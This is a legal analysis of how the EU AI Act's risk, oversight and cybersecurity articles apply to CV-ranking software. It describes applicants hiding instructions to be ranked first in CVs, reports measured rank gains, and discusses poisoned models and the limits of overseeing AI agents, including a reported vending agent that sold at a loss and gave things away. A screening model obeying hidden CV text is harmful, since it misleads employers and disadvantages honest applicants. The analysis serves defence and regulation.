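The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not mention motive. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, adds a note that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A second note says that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users". The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and is not yet binding, but the notes make sense, because applicants in the bottom half of a ranking suffer equally whether a recruiter never reads that half out of laziness or out of dislike for their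 surnames.

### Hidden text in real applications

Many screening products now use a large language model, which receives the vendor's instructions and the applicant's CV together as text. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes the weakness as untrusted text from a candidate reaching the channel that carries the model's instructions. An applicant can exploit this by adding a request to be ranked first, hidden from human readers but readable by the model. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system later reads as input, in order to change the system's behaviour.

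Applicants do hide text in CVs, though seldom in this form. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the authors, and flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the dataset with the longer history, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden keywords or work experience, with no instruction to the model. In the newer dataset, roughly one CV in 900 contained an explicit instruction.

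Zhang and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, although they call it a lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about one in seven flagged CVs was a false positive. They also read 100 CVs that neither of their two detectors had flagged, and found no hidden text. But a sample that small could easily contain no cases even if 1% of unflagged CVs had hidden text, which would double the total.

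How much an applicant gains depends on the model and on the competition. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. When the candidates were equally good, adding an instruction to one CV raised it by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. A sentence that only flattered the candidate worked as well with DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised the CV by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini.

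In another test, five candidates had ten years' experience and the other five had five years'. When a less experienced candidate's CV contained the instruction, that candidate rose by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. Only four of the other nine candidates were equally inexperienced, so part of that rise came from overtaking more experienced candidates.

The trick works best when few people try it. Among equally good candidates, the gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell almost to zero once about 80% of the CVs contained such text. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, a vacancy with 400 applicants would attract about four CVs with hidden text, so anyone who included an instruction would be one of only a few. The experiment used one job, ten CVs at a time and two models since overtaken by newer ones, so the exact figures will not carry over to every product. But because the gain depended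 on how many CVs were manipulated, vendors should test their own software with one or two manipulated CVs in a pool, and also with many.

### Does Article 9 cover the applicant?

"Misuse" is an awkward term for what an applicant does. The Act defines misuse as a kind of *use*, and the employer uses the ranking software, while the applicant only supplies a document that goes into it. The note about "all types of relevant users" in the CEN-CENELEC draft helps little, because the draft elsewhere describes a system's accompanying documentation as information for the user, or for those responsible for its use and upkeep. Applicants receive no such documentation, which suggests that the note refers to recruiters and employers.

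The vendor has to deal with hidden text either way. When the software reads the manipulated CV, the recruiter is using it as the vendor intended, and Article 9(2)(a) covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use, whoever causes them. Under Recital 65 of the Act, these include risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this recital alongside 488 questions that a provider of recruitment software should answer before claiming conformity. Hidden text in CVs has been a documented practice for years, so a vendor could hardly call it unforeseeable.

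It is harder to say which protected interest is at stake. If a cheat pushes an honest applicant from 20th to 21st place and out of the interviews, the result is unfair but not obviously discriminatory. The link to fundamental rights is stronger if some groups cheat more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that the practice varied systematically with applicants' demographics, industry and job function. If men hid text more often than women, for instance, the software would systematically push women down the list. A vendor that never looked for such a pattern could not show that the risk was acceptable.

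### Is the applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

Article 15(5) applies whether or not there is a risk to fundamental rights, but the attacker must be an "unauthorised third party", and the Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". The applicant is clearly a third party, because they belong to neither the vendor nor the employer. Whether they are unauthorised depends on what the permission has to cover. The employer invited applications, so the applicant may lawfully put a CV into the system, but the invitation was to describe a career, and the employer gave nobody permission to dictate the ranking.

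An applicant should not fall outside Article 15(5) merely because they are allowed to submit a CV. The provision's list of threats includes adversarial examples, which attackers often deliver through a system's ordinary input. For example, someone who wears a patterned scarf to confuse a face recognition camera is entitled to walk past it. If lawful access made a person "authorised", the entry for adversarial examples would not cover many of the attacks it was written for.

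Other texts support this view, although none of them binds a court. Recital 76, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties", which emphasizes intent. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses "malicious" in its definition of cybersecurity and "unauthorized" in its introduction, so the drafters apparently saw little difference between the two words. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection as an attack and names documents as one way to deliver it. Punzi and colleagues also place their question about hidden text in CVs under Article 15(5).

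The attacker must also exploit a vulnerability, which here is the model's failure to separate the vendor's instructions from the applicant's text. On balance, Article 15(5) covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV.

### Does the hidden text make the model "make a mistake"?

Article 15(5) describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden instruction in a CV fits this description even though vendors want the language model to follow instructions, because the product's purpose is to rank candidates by how well they fit the job. A ranking that an applicant has dictated is plainly wrong by that standard. The draft definition from CEN-CENELEC fits too, because it covers small changes to an input that lead to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and one sentence in a two-page CV is a small change. Even if a court disagreed,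 the general duty of resilience would still apply.

Hidden keywords are far more common, but it is less clear that they count as an attack. Suppose an applicant hides a list of twelve programming languages in a CV. If the applicant knows all twelve, the list contains nothing false, and the model may simply give it too much weight. If the applicant knows only three, the list misleads the model, but a visible list would do the same, and nobody treats an exaggerated CV as a cyberattack. However, the recruiter cannot question a hidden list, because the software scores text that the recruiter does not see. That is a good reason to treat hidden keywords as an attack too, though an authority could also regard them as ordinary dishonesty, which employers have always had to check for themselves.

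### Should the recruiter notice?

Article 14 adds little here unless the vendor builds something that makes hidden text visible. Otherwise, the recruiter sees an ordinary CV ranked first. A careful recruiter may wonder how it got there if the candidate is weak, but there is nothing to notice if the candidate is about as good as the next five. Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation was most reliable in pools of similarly qualified candidates. How often reviewers catch errors they can see is a separate problem.

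Article 14(4)(a) requires the vendor to enable the recruiter to detect anomalies. The vendor could do this by displaying the extracted text beside the page, or by flagging any passage that appears in only one of them. Telling recruiters in the instructions to watch for hidden text would not be enough.

General-purpose detection tools may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of the 100, because they look for suspicious instructions and most of the hidden text reads like normal CV content. The third found 87 but raised so many false alarms that fewer than one flag in 100 was correct. The researchers' own detectors look for text that software can extract but a person cannot see. The cheaper one costs about a hundredth of a US cent per CV and the more precise one about 1.3 cents, or roughly $5 for 400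 applicants. At these prices, a vendor could hardly argue that detection is disproportionate to the risk.

However, a flag should not lead to automatic rejection. Decorative lettering, watermarks from file converters and leftovers from CV templates all produced false alarms. If an innocent applicant lost a job because of a template, the security measure would have caused a new harm, and Article 9(4) requires the vendor to consider such interactions between requirements. A safer design would score only visible text and show the flagged passage to the recruiter. Article 9(5) ranks this kind of measure first because it removes much of the problem through design. An applicant could still address the model in visible text, but the recruiter would be able to read it.

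### Where does robustness end and cybersecurity begin?

Nolte and colleagues read the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) as covering unintentional disturbances and the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) as covering intentional ones. On this view, invisible text in a CV is a robustness problem if a template left it there by accident and a cybersecurity problem if someone added it to cheat, even though both can distort a score and the two files may be identical.

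*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) follows machine learning research in counting two kinds of robustness: *natural* robustness, against disturbances that occur by themselves, and *adversarial* robustness, against inputs that somebody manipulates to mislead the model. ISO/IEC 25059, a technical standard on the quality of AI systems, also lists adversarial data among the threats to robustness.

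Whether attacks also count under Article 15(4) has legal consequences. If they did, vendors would have to meet its stricter standard, "as resilient as possible", for attacks as well. The robustness duty would also cover attacks by people who are not "unauthorised third parties", since Article 15(4) doesn't mention who causes an error. For some products, compliance with another EU law can prove compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 but not the robustness part.

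The Act's structure supports Nolte and colleagues' reading, because it deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Recital 75 likewise explains robustness in terms of errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, while Recital 76 explains cybersecurity in terms of malicious attempts. But the separation is not complete. Article 15(4) mentions errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, and does not exclude those that people cause on purpose. Nolte and colleagues themselves point out a clash with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm networks, information systems or the people who depend on them. Under that definition, an accident can count as a cyber threat.

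Intent is also hard to establish. The software cannot distinguish a list of skills that an applicant hid from one inherited from a template, and often the vendor can't either. If the vendor waited to find out before choosing which duty to follow, people would be unprotected in the meantime. It is more practical to test the software with both kinds of file, apply one fix and record the results under both paragraphs.

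Robustness is hard to define even within its own scope. Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting only general objectives, without metrics or acceptable thresholds. They start from the common idea that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. They show that this idea settles very little until someone specifies, for a given system, what has to stay stable and against which disturbances.

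For the CV-ranking software, the output that has to stay stable might be the membership of the top twenty or the exact order of all 400 applicants. The disturbances might be bad scans, unusual job titles, a change of language or hidden text. A vendor could choose the combination that is easiest to pass, report that the top twenty barely changes when the scans are slightly crooked, and describe the product as robust. Article 15 does not expressly rule this out, although Article 9 would still require the vendor to deal with the foreseeable risks it had left out of the test.

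Some of the vagueness is unavoidable, because one article has to cover hiring software, insulin pumps and border cameras. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and propose layers of standards. General standards would define terms and set principles, while standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter in that field. A shared repository of tests would keep both up to date. A recruitment standard could then require a test with hidden text, so vendors would no longer have to infer from the words "third parties" whether they need one.

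### A dishonest employee

Suppose a recruiter with a valid password quietly moves a cousin from 210th place to 3rd in the software's ranking. The software has worked correctly, and the recruiter has used the override function that Article 14 requires. Article 14 offers little protection when the overseer is the one misusing the system. Article 9 fits best, because favouritism by a user is foreseeable and the draft standard expressly includes intentional misuse. Sensible measures would be to log each change with a name and a reason, and to have a second person check large jumps.

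Article 15(5) fits poorly because the recruiter is allowed to change rankings. It would fit better if the recruiter used a colleague's password or altered scoring settings reserved for administrators, since those acts are unauthorised. Even then, an employee of the deployer is arguably not a "third party". An engineer at the vendor who plants false records in the training data is even harder to describe as a third party, though the engineer may cause the same damage as an outside intruder.

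Nolte and colleagues do not discuss whether employees count as third parties. Punzi and colleagues assume that a provider must consider employees. Under Article 15(5), they ask which "internal and external threat actors" the provider has identified. They also place some insider problems under Article 15(4), including unusual patterns of use by authorised people and the poisoning of new data by authorised staff in systems that continue to learn. This is prudent advice, but their questions are a compliance aid and cannot extend what the law requires.

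Article 15(1) supports a stronger legal argument, because it requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without specifying any type of attacker. A vendor whose engineers could all rewrite the training data unnoticed would struggle to show that its security was appropriate. Article 9(2)(a) also supports the argument, because a system with poisoned training data endangers applicants even when recruiters use it as intended. These general provisions, rather than the one about attacks, therefore probably cover the engineer.

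### An employer that misuses the system

An employer might buy the ranking software for recruitment and run it on the CVs of its own staff to decide whom to dismiss. Or it might word job adverts so that the software ranks applicants over 50 at the bottom. Article 15(5) does not cover either case, since the employer has paid for access and exploits no technical weakness. Article 15(4) does not cover them either, because the software works as designed. Human oversight is also of little use, because the recruiter takes orders from the employer.

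That leaves Article 9, which covers such conduct if it is reasonably foreseeable and the vendor can reasonably do something about it. Both examples are foreseeable. The vendor can limit use on existing staff by designing the software to accept only applications for an open vacancy. Punzi and colleagues suggest logging departures from normal use, for example when an employer applies software designed for engineers to senior executives.

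The vendor can do little about the coded vacancies. It could warn the employer when the top twenty candidates for one are unusually young, but preventing the misuse beyond that depends on the employer's own obligations and discrimination law.

### Stolen data that changes no ranking

Article 15(5) appears to cover attacks that expose data without changing how a system works. Suppose an outsider obtains details of 50,000 past applicants, and the software goes on ranking exactly as before. The first sentence of Article 15(5) does not seem to apply, because nobody has altered the system's use, outputs or performance. But the list later in the paragraph includes confidentiality attacks, which often alter none of these, and it would make little sense if the first sentence excluded them. Recital 76 supports the broader reading, since it also mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security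 properties".

For the technical standards, at least, it matters how the outsider obtained the data. CEN-CENELEC define a confidentiality attack by examples, such as extracting or reconstructing sensitive training data through the system's outputs or interfaces. One form is membership inference, where the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A manager might use it to find out whether an employee had applied to a competitor. A vendor that followed the finished standard would have to consider such attacks.

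If the outsider copied the same 50,000 records from a badly protected server, the draft would not cover the attack, because it leaves conventional IT security to other standards. The law itself is broader. Under Recital 76, providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account as appropriate, and Article 9 covers the risk to applicants' privacy if it stems from the AI system. Articles 9 and 15 may not cover a server that only stores old CVs and plays no part in the ranking, although data protection law does.

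The recruiter could do nothing about either theft, because the rankings would look normal throughout.

### A model that was already poisoned

A vendor may build on another company's model without knowing that someone tampered with the model's training data two years earlier. Article 15(5) covers the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", and it doesn't require the attack to have happened after the vendor obtained the model or the attacker to have heard of the vendor.

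The words "used in training" create a gap. They cover a vendor that trains the purchased model further on its own hiring data, but Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment products that use a purchased general-purpose model without further training. On a literal reading, that model is a component used in *ranking*, not in training. The general duty of resilience should still apply, since the attacker has exploited a weakness in the product to alter its outputs.

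The larger problem is that the vendor may not get the evidence it needs from the supplier of a general-purpose model, even though the vendor remains responsible for the conformity of its own product. Punzi and colleagues explain that suppliers owe the companies that build on their models only high-level information about the model, how they developed it and where the data came from. The detailed technical documentation goes to the authorities, and trade secrets can restrict access further. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, but the Commission's AI Office has not yet published the voluntary contract terms it is supposed to recommend.

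A vendor can take several steps to reduce a risk hidden inside someone else's model, so it has only a weak argument that the risk falls outside Article 9 as one it cannot reasonably reduce. It can check that the file it received is the one the supplier released, test the rankings for unexplained preferences, repeat the tests after every update and negotiate a right to information about security incidents. It can also choose a different supplier. These steps do not guarantee that it will find a well-hidden manipulation, especially one that affects only CVs with a rare phrase. If the supplier's data were skewed by accident rather than by an attacker, the same tests would be evidence of robustness, not cybersecurity.

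## Can human oversight make up for an inaccurate or insecure system?

A vendor that can't easily fix a fault in its CV-ranking software may be tempted to leave the fault in and write in its risk assessment that a recruiter checks every result. The recruiter then counts as the measure that reduces the residual risk to an acceptable level. The Act leaves some room for this, since Article 9(5) allows control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate through design, and Article 14(2) directs oversight at risks that persist despite the other requirements. But this lowers the risk only if recruiters catch enough of the software's errors without adding too many of their own.

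### How many wrong decisions remain after a review?

Suppose the software divides *n* CVs into those that go forward and those that it rejects, and a recruiter confirms or reverses each result. The calculation needs three rates:

- *e*, the share of results that the software gets wrong;
- *c*, the share of those errors that the recruiter catches and corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct results that the recruiter wrongly overturns.

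The number of wrong decisions left after the review is

*n·e·(1 − c) + n·(1 − e)·f*

The first part is the number of errors the recruiter misses, and the second is the number the recruiter adds. The table applies the formula to 10,000 CVs, with *f* at 2%. All the rates are illustrative.

| Situation | Errors by the software | Errors the recruiter misses | Errors the recruiter adds | Wrong decisions left |
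|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, *e* = 4%, *c* = 50% | 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| Normal use, *e* = 4%, *c* = 20% | 400 | 320 | 192 | 512 |
| Attack, *e* = 8%, *c* still 50% | 800 | 400 | 184 | 584 |
| Attack, *e* = 8%, *c* = 10% | 800 | 720 | 184 | 904 |

In the first row, the recruiter corrects 200 errors and adds 192, so 10,000 reviews result in only eight fewer wrong decisions. In the second row, review increases the number of errors from 400 with the software alone to 512. In general, review reduces errors only if *e·c* is greater than *(1 − e)·f*. With *e* at 4% and *f* at 2%, recruiters have to catch more than 48% of the software's errors to reduce the total.

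This becomes harder as the software gets more accurate. If *e* fell to 1%, a recruiter who caught all 100 errors would still wrongly overturn 198 of the 9,900 correct results. Article 14 requires oversight however accurate the software is, so the vendor could not drop it, but it could change what the recruiter does.

For example, the software could flag the 1,000 CVs it is least sure about. Suppose these contain 240 of the 400 errors. A recruiter with time to read them properly might catch 192 of the 240 errors (80%) and wrongly overturn about 15 of the 760 correct decisions (2%). That would leave about 223 wrong decisions, compared with 392 in the first row, and require a tenth of the reading.

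A single total also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. A weak candidate invited by mistake is checked again at the interview, but nobody looks again at a strong candidate whom both the software and the recruiter have rejected. If recruiters caught most of the wrong invitations but few of the wrong rejections, *c* could look acceptable even though rejected applicants gained very little. The vendor should therefore calculate separate figures for wrong rejections and for groups such as women or applicants with Polish CVs.

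### Why the share of errors caught depends on their cause

Recruiters find some kinds of error much more easily than others, and *c* is an average over all of them. Suppose 300 of the 400 errors come from garbled scans, which leave obvious gaps in the text, and recruiters catch 60% of these. The other 100 come from the model's learned preference for certain past employers. These look like ordinary judgements, and recruiters catch only 20%. Overall they catch 200 of the 400 errors, so *c* is 50%. If the vendor then fixes the scanning problem, only the 100 subtle errors remain and *c* drops to 20%, although the recruiters are as good at catching each kind of error as before.

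An attack can reduce *c* much further, because an attacker can choose errors that look right. The scanner's errors are random nonsense, but somebody who poisons the training data to favour one college will push up graduates who seem plausible. In the last row of the table, the attack doubles *e* to 8% and cuts *c* to 10%, which leaves 904 wrong decisions.

The third row shows the result if the vendor scores security and oversight separately. Its security team might correctly estimate that a successful attack doubles the error rate, and its oversight team might correctly measure that recruiters catch half of all ordinary errors. Combining the two results gives 584 wrong decisions, which is 320 too few. To get the right figure, the vendor has to attack the system in a trial and see what recruiters do with the output.

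Flagging CVs with uncertain results doesn't solve the problem either. Software that follows a hidden instruction may give its result a high confidence score, so it would not flag the CV. If an attack caused 400 more errors among CVs outside the 1,000 flagged ones, the recruiter would never open those CVs, and the number of wrong decisions in the earlier example would rise from 223 to 623.

Recruiters may also get worse at overseeing the software as it improves. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, builds an economic model of the payments that a provider could promise customers in case human oversight fails. Bauer assumes that people become less able to oversee a system when it is good. This is plausible, because they get little practice at correcting it. If the software makes one error in every 1,000 CVs, a recruiter who reads 50 a day would see about one error a month. Bauer adds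 that a regulator can observe whether a company assigned and trained somebody, but that this is weak evidence that the person could correct a bad result.

### What experiments have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that the policies could do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective, but no outside body checks the evidence for this before hiring software goes on sale.

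The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has since tested whether professionals in hiring and lending would correct a discriminatory AI system they were overseeing (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

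In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth EUR 4.30. An investment tripled the loan to 300 units, and they decided how much to repay.

The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score. In the hiring task, the generic model was correct about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. They had no separate data for a final test and warn that these figures may be too high.

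That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive it from a generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually done. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair model that relying on it would not.

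Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair model did not, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women and against Italian applicants. Advice that people mostly ignore can have this effect because it repeatedly shifts decisions in the same direction. For example, if it raises the chance of choosing the man from 50% to 55%, 1,000 choices between a man and a woman will result in about 550 jobs for men and 450 for women.

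The professionals also had their own preferences. Germans and Italians, for example, each preferred people of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices as much with a model's advice as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The experiment suggests that *f* can be high. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model, so their overrides did more harm than good by the standard that determined their pay. By the standard of equal treatment, however, overriding the generic model could be a correction even when it reduced the professional's pay. A vendor that tests its own oversight has to decide beforehand which results count as errors, or it cannot calculate *c* or *f*.

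The task was much simpler than real recruitment. Participants compared six characteristics in a table, never saw a CV and received no feedback, and the hiring models predicted skill at sums rather than job performance. A vendor therefore cannot copy values of *c* and *f* from the experiment into its risk assessment. The experiment is still good evidence against assuming that professionals will correct a biased system, or that a warning in the instructions will make them do so.

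Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest part of the reason. These participants saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to override an output, but does not specify when they should.

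Other studies have found the opposite problem. Bauer cites a randomised study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of the errors that remained at the end, not the share of the software's errors that the clinicians missed. Suppose 5 of 11 remaining errors came from trusting the software. The clinicians would have caught one error if the software had made six (*c* = 17%), and 55 if it had made 60 (*c* = 92%).

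A recruiter who trusts the software too much (automation bias) has a low *c*, and one who trusts it too little (algorithm aversion) has a high *f*. Both are bad for a vendor that relies on the recruiter. Training that only tells recruiters to be more sceptical may raise both rates, so whether it helps depends on how often the software is wrong.

### When do people improve the results?

People sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in the United States where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

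Staff at the hotline had information beyond the score, such as what the caller had told them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals would also see. The professionals had no facts that the generic model lacked, and less information than someone who could phone the applicant. The hotline staff were also doing their normal work, while the professionals were making 12 unfamiliar choices online.

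Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. This fits the formula, because a person who is worse at the task than the software will often be wrong when they disagree with it.

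People may therefore be most useful in cases that software handles badly. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, calls human judgement indispensable when a credit decision is ambiguous. In recruitment, an ambiguous case might be an applicant who spent six years running a family farm and now wants to manage a warehouse. The CV may not resemble anything in the software's training data, but a recruiter can see how the experience is relevant or ask about it.

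### When may a provider rely on the recruiter?

A vendor can reasonably list the recruiter as a risk measure if it has already made all technically feasible design changes and has evidence that recruiters catch the particular errors that remain. That evidence has to involve errors with the same cause. A trial in which recruiters spotted garbled scans doesn't show whether they would notice that the software marks down applicants for parental leave.

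Recruiters also need information that does not depend on the software. If the software extracts text incorrectly, a recruiter who sees only the extracted text will miss the error, but one who opens the original file may catch it. An explanation panel is a weak check because the model that made the error also generates the explanation.

The time allowed for review also matters. Reviewing 10,000 CVs at three minutes each takes 500 hours. If the employer allows 50 hours, each CV gets 18 seconds, so the vendor cannot use a value of *c* from a trial in which recruiters took three minutes. The vendor could state in the instructions how much time the measure requires, or reduce the number of CVs that need a review.

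Small trials can mislead. Suppose a vendor plants 20 errors and recruiters catch 10. The best estimate of *c* is 50%, just above the 48% needed in the first example. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the vendor would not know whether the review helped or did harm. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, it would need about 400 planted errors, spread over many recruiters.

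Even a good trial becomes outdated when the software, the applicants or the recruiters change. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together, because testing the AI alone would not reveal biases that people add. They also suggest giving decision-makers data on their own performance and a way to justify their overrides. An employer could also add a few invented applicants with known errors to each large batch, and remove them before anyone sends an invitation.

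If the vendor cannot show that recruiters catch a given kind of error, the vendor should set *c* to zero for that error and judge whether the risk is still acceptable. The Act does not state this strict rule, but Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk, and the provider cannot do that by subtracting an effect it has never measured. For attacks, zero will often be close to the true value, because the recruiter may have no way to see that anything is wrong.

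### Human review does not change the classification

Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot exempt a system from high-risk classification by arguing that it merely assists a human decision or by adding a requirement that a person be involved. As Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, quotes the guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

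Bauer describes the draft more narrowly, saying that a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. That would suggest that a reviewer who can overturn the output does take it out. The passage that Data Protection Report quotes contains no such condition, and its reasoning rules one out, because the reviewer's power does not change the purpose for which the vendor sells the system.

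The recruiter's role can still matter indirectly. Data Protection Report notes that the type of human involvement may help a provider show that its system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that a person then makes. This would not help the vendor of the CV-ranking software, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines by early December 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), there is no formal timetable for them, and they will not be binding either. This point seems unlikely to change, though, because otherwise almost any provider could take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a button for a person to press.

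### Can anyone oversee an AI agent?

So far, the software has produced a ranking and then stopped until the recruiter acted. An AI agent pursues a goal through a long series of actions with little human involvement, often using tools such as email and web search. A hiring agent might read the CVs, look up the applicants online, email them questions, score the answers, book interviews and send out rejections.

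An agent that selects job applicants is high-risk, though not all agents are. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft guidelines require companies to assess a group of cooperating agents as a whole, so a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the work into small tasks. Data Protection Report notes that an employer that builds its own agent to sift CVs can also become its provider.

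Agents make human oversight much harder because they can take many steps in each case. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps for each applicant and gets 1% of the steps wrong, independently of one another. About 18% of applicants will then have at least one error in their case. For 10,000 applicants, the agent takes 200,000 steps, perhaps in a single night. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need nearly 1,700 hours.

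Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. Overseers can monitor and override an agent only if they can follow its behaviour in real time. This is difficult when the agent works faster than people can read and interacts with other agents, and when nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions. The provider may not know enough to help, because the underlying model's supplier does not have to disclose enough detail about it.

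They also doubt that emergency measures will solve the problem. A kill switch shuts the system down in response to events specified in advance, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm in a way nobody listed. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state after an irreversible action. For example, if an employer's agent has sent 3,000 rejection emails, restoring yesterday's version of its database won't retract them.

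Gardhouse and colleagues also object that deployers may lack an incentive to oversee agents effectively, because doing so can be expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is that it works alone. Although the Act requires providers to design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not clearly require deployers to implement the specified measures.

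An experiment by the AI company Anthropic illustrates how agents fail. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

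A vending machine is not a high-risk system, and nobody can say how much the oversight contributed because Anthropic changed the models at the same time. The result from the second office is more useful to a provider because oversight that had seemed to work elsewhere failed there, where people treated the agent differently. A vendor of hiring agents should therefore not assume that a trial with friendly test applicants will predict what happens with real ones.

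A good reply to the argument about Article 14 is that the article requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. A provider that cannot do this may not put the system on the market, so the article does not assume that people can control every agent. On this reading, the difficulty of controlling agents is a reason for the rule rather than a defect in it. Article 14(4) also requires the five abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider can choose a form of oversight other than watching every step.

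The provider of a hiring agent could let it read, compare and draft at full speed, but hold every email and rejection until a recruiter approves it. The system would then have a safe state, because nothing irreversible would happen without approval. If only two of the 20 steps for each applicant needed approval, the recruiter would check 20,000 steps instead of 200,000. At 30 seconds each, those 20,000 checks would take about 167 hours.

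Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a precise way to compare such arrangements. They borrow the idea of an oracle from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can and cannot work out. An oracle is an outside source that a program can consult for answers, and in their model the human plays this part. They distinguish three arrangements and show that legal status and safety vary greatly between them:

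- With *trivial monitoring*, the program finishes by itself, whatever the person sees.
- With a *single endpoint action*, the program puts one question to the person at the end, and the answer decides the result.
- With *highly involved interaction*, the program can consult the person many times as it works, and later questions can depend on earlier answers.

A recruiter who approves the agent's final shortlist performs a single endpoint action, and the agent may already have emailed thousands of people by then. Holding each email for approval requires the third arrangement. A vendor that writes "human in the loop" in its risk assessment without specifying the arrangement therefore tells readers very little about the risk.

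The provider still has to predict which steps are dangerous, as Gardhouse and colleagues could object, just as it has to predict the events that trigger a kill switch. But listing the actions an agent cannot undo is much easier than listing every situation in which it might go wrong. The provider can also hold every action it has not classed as safe. This would not catch everything, since an agent could still lower an applicant's score because of an instruction hidden in another document, and the recruiter would see only a well-written rejection waiting for approval.

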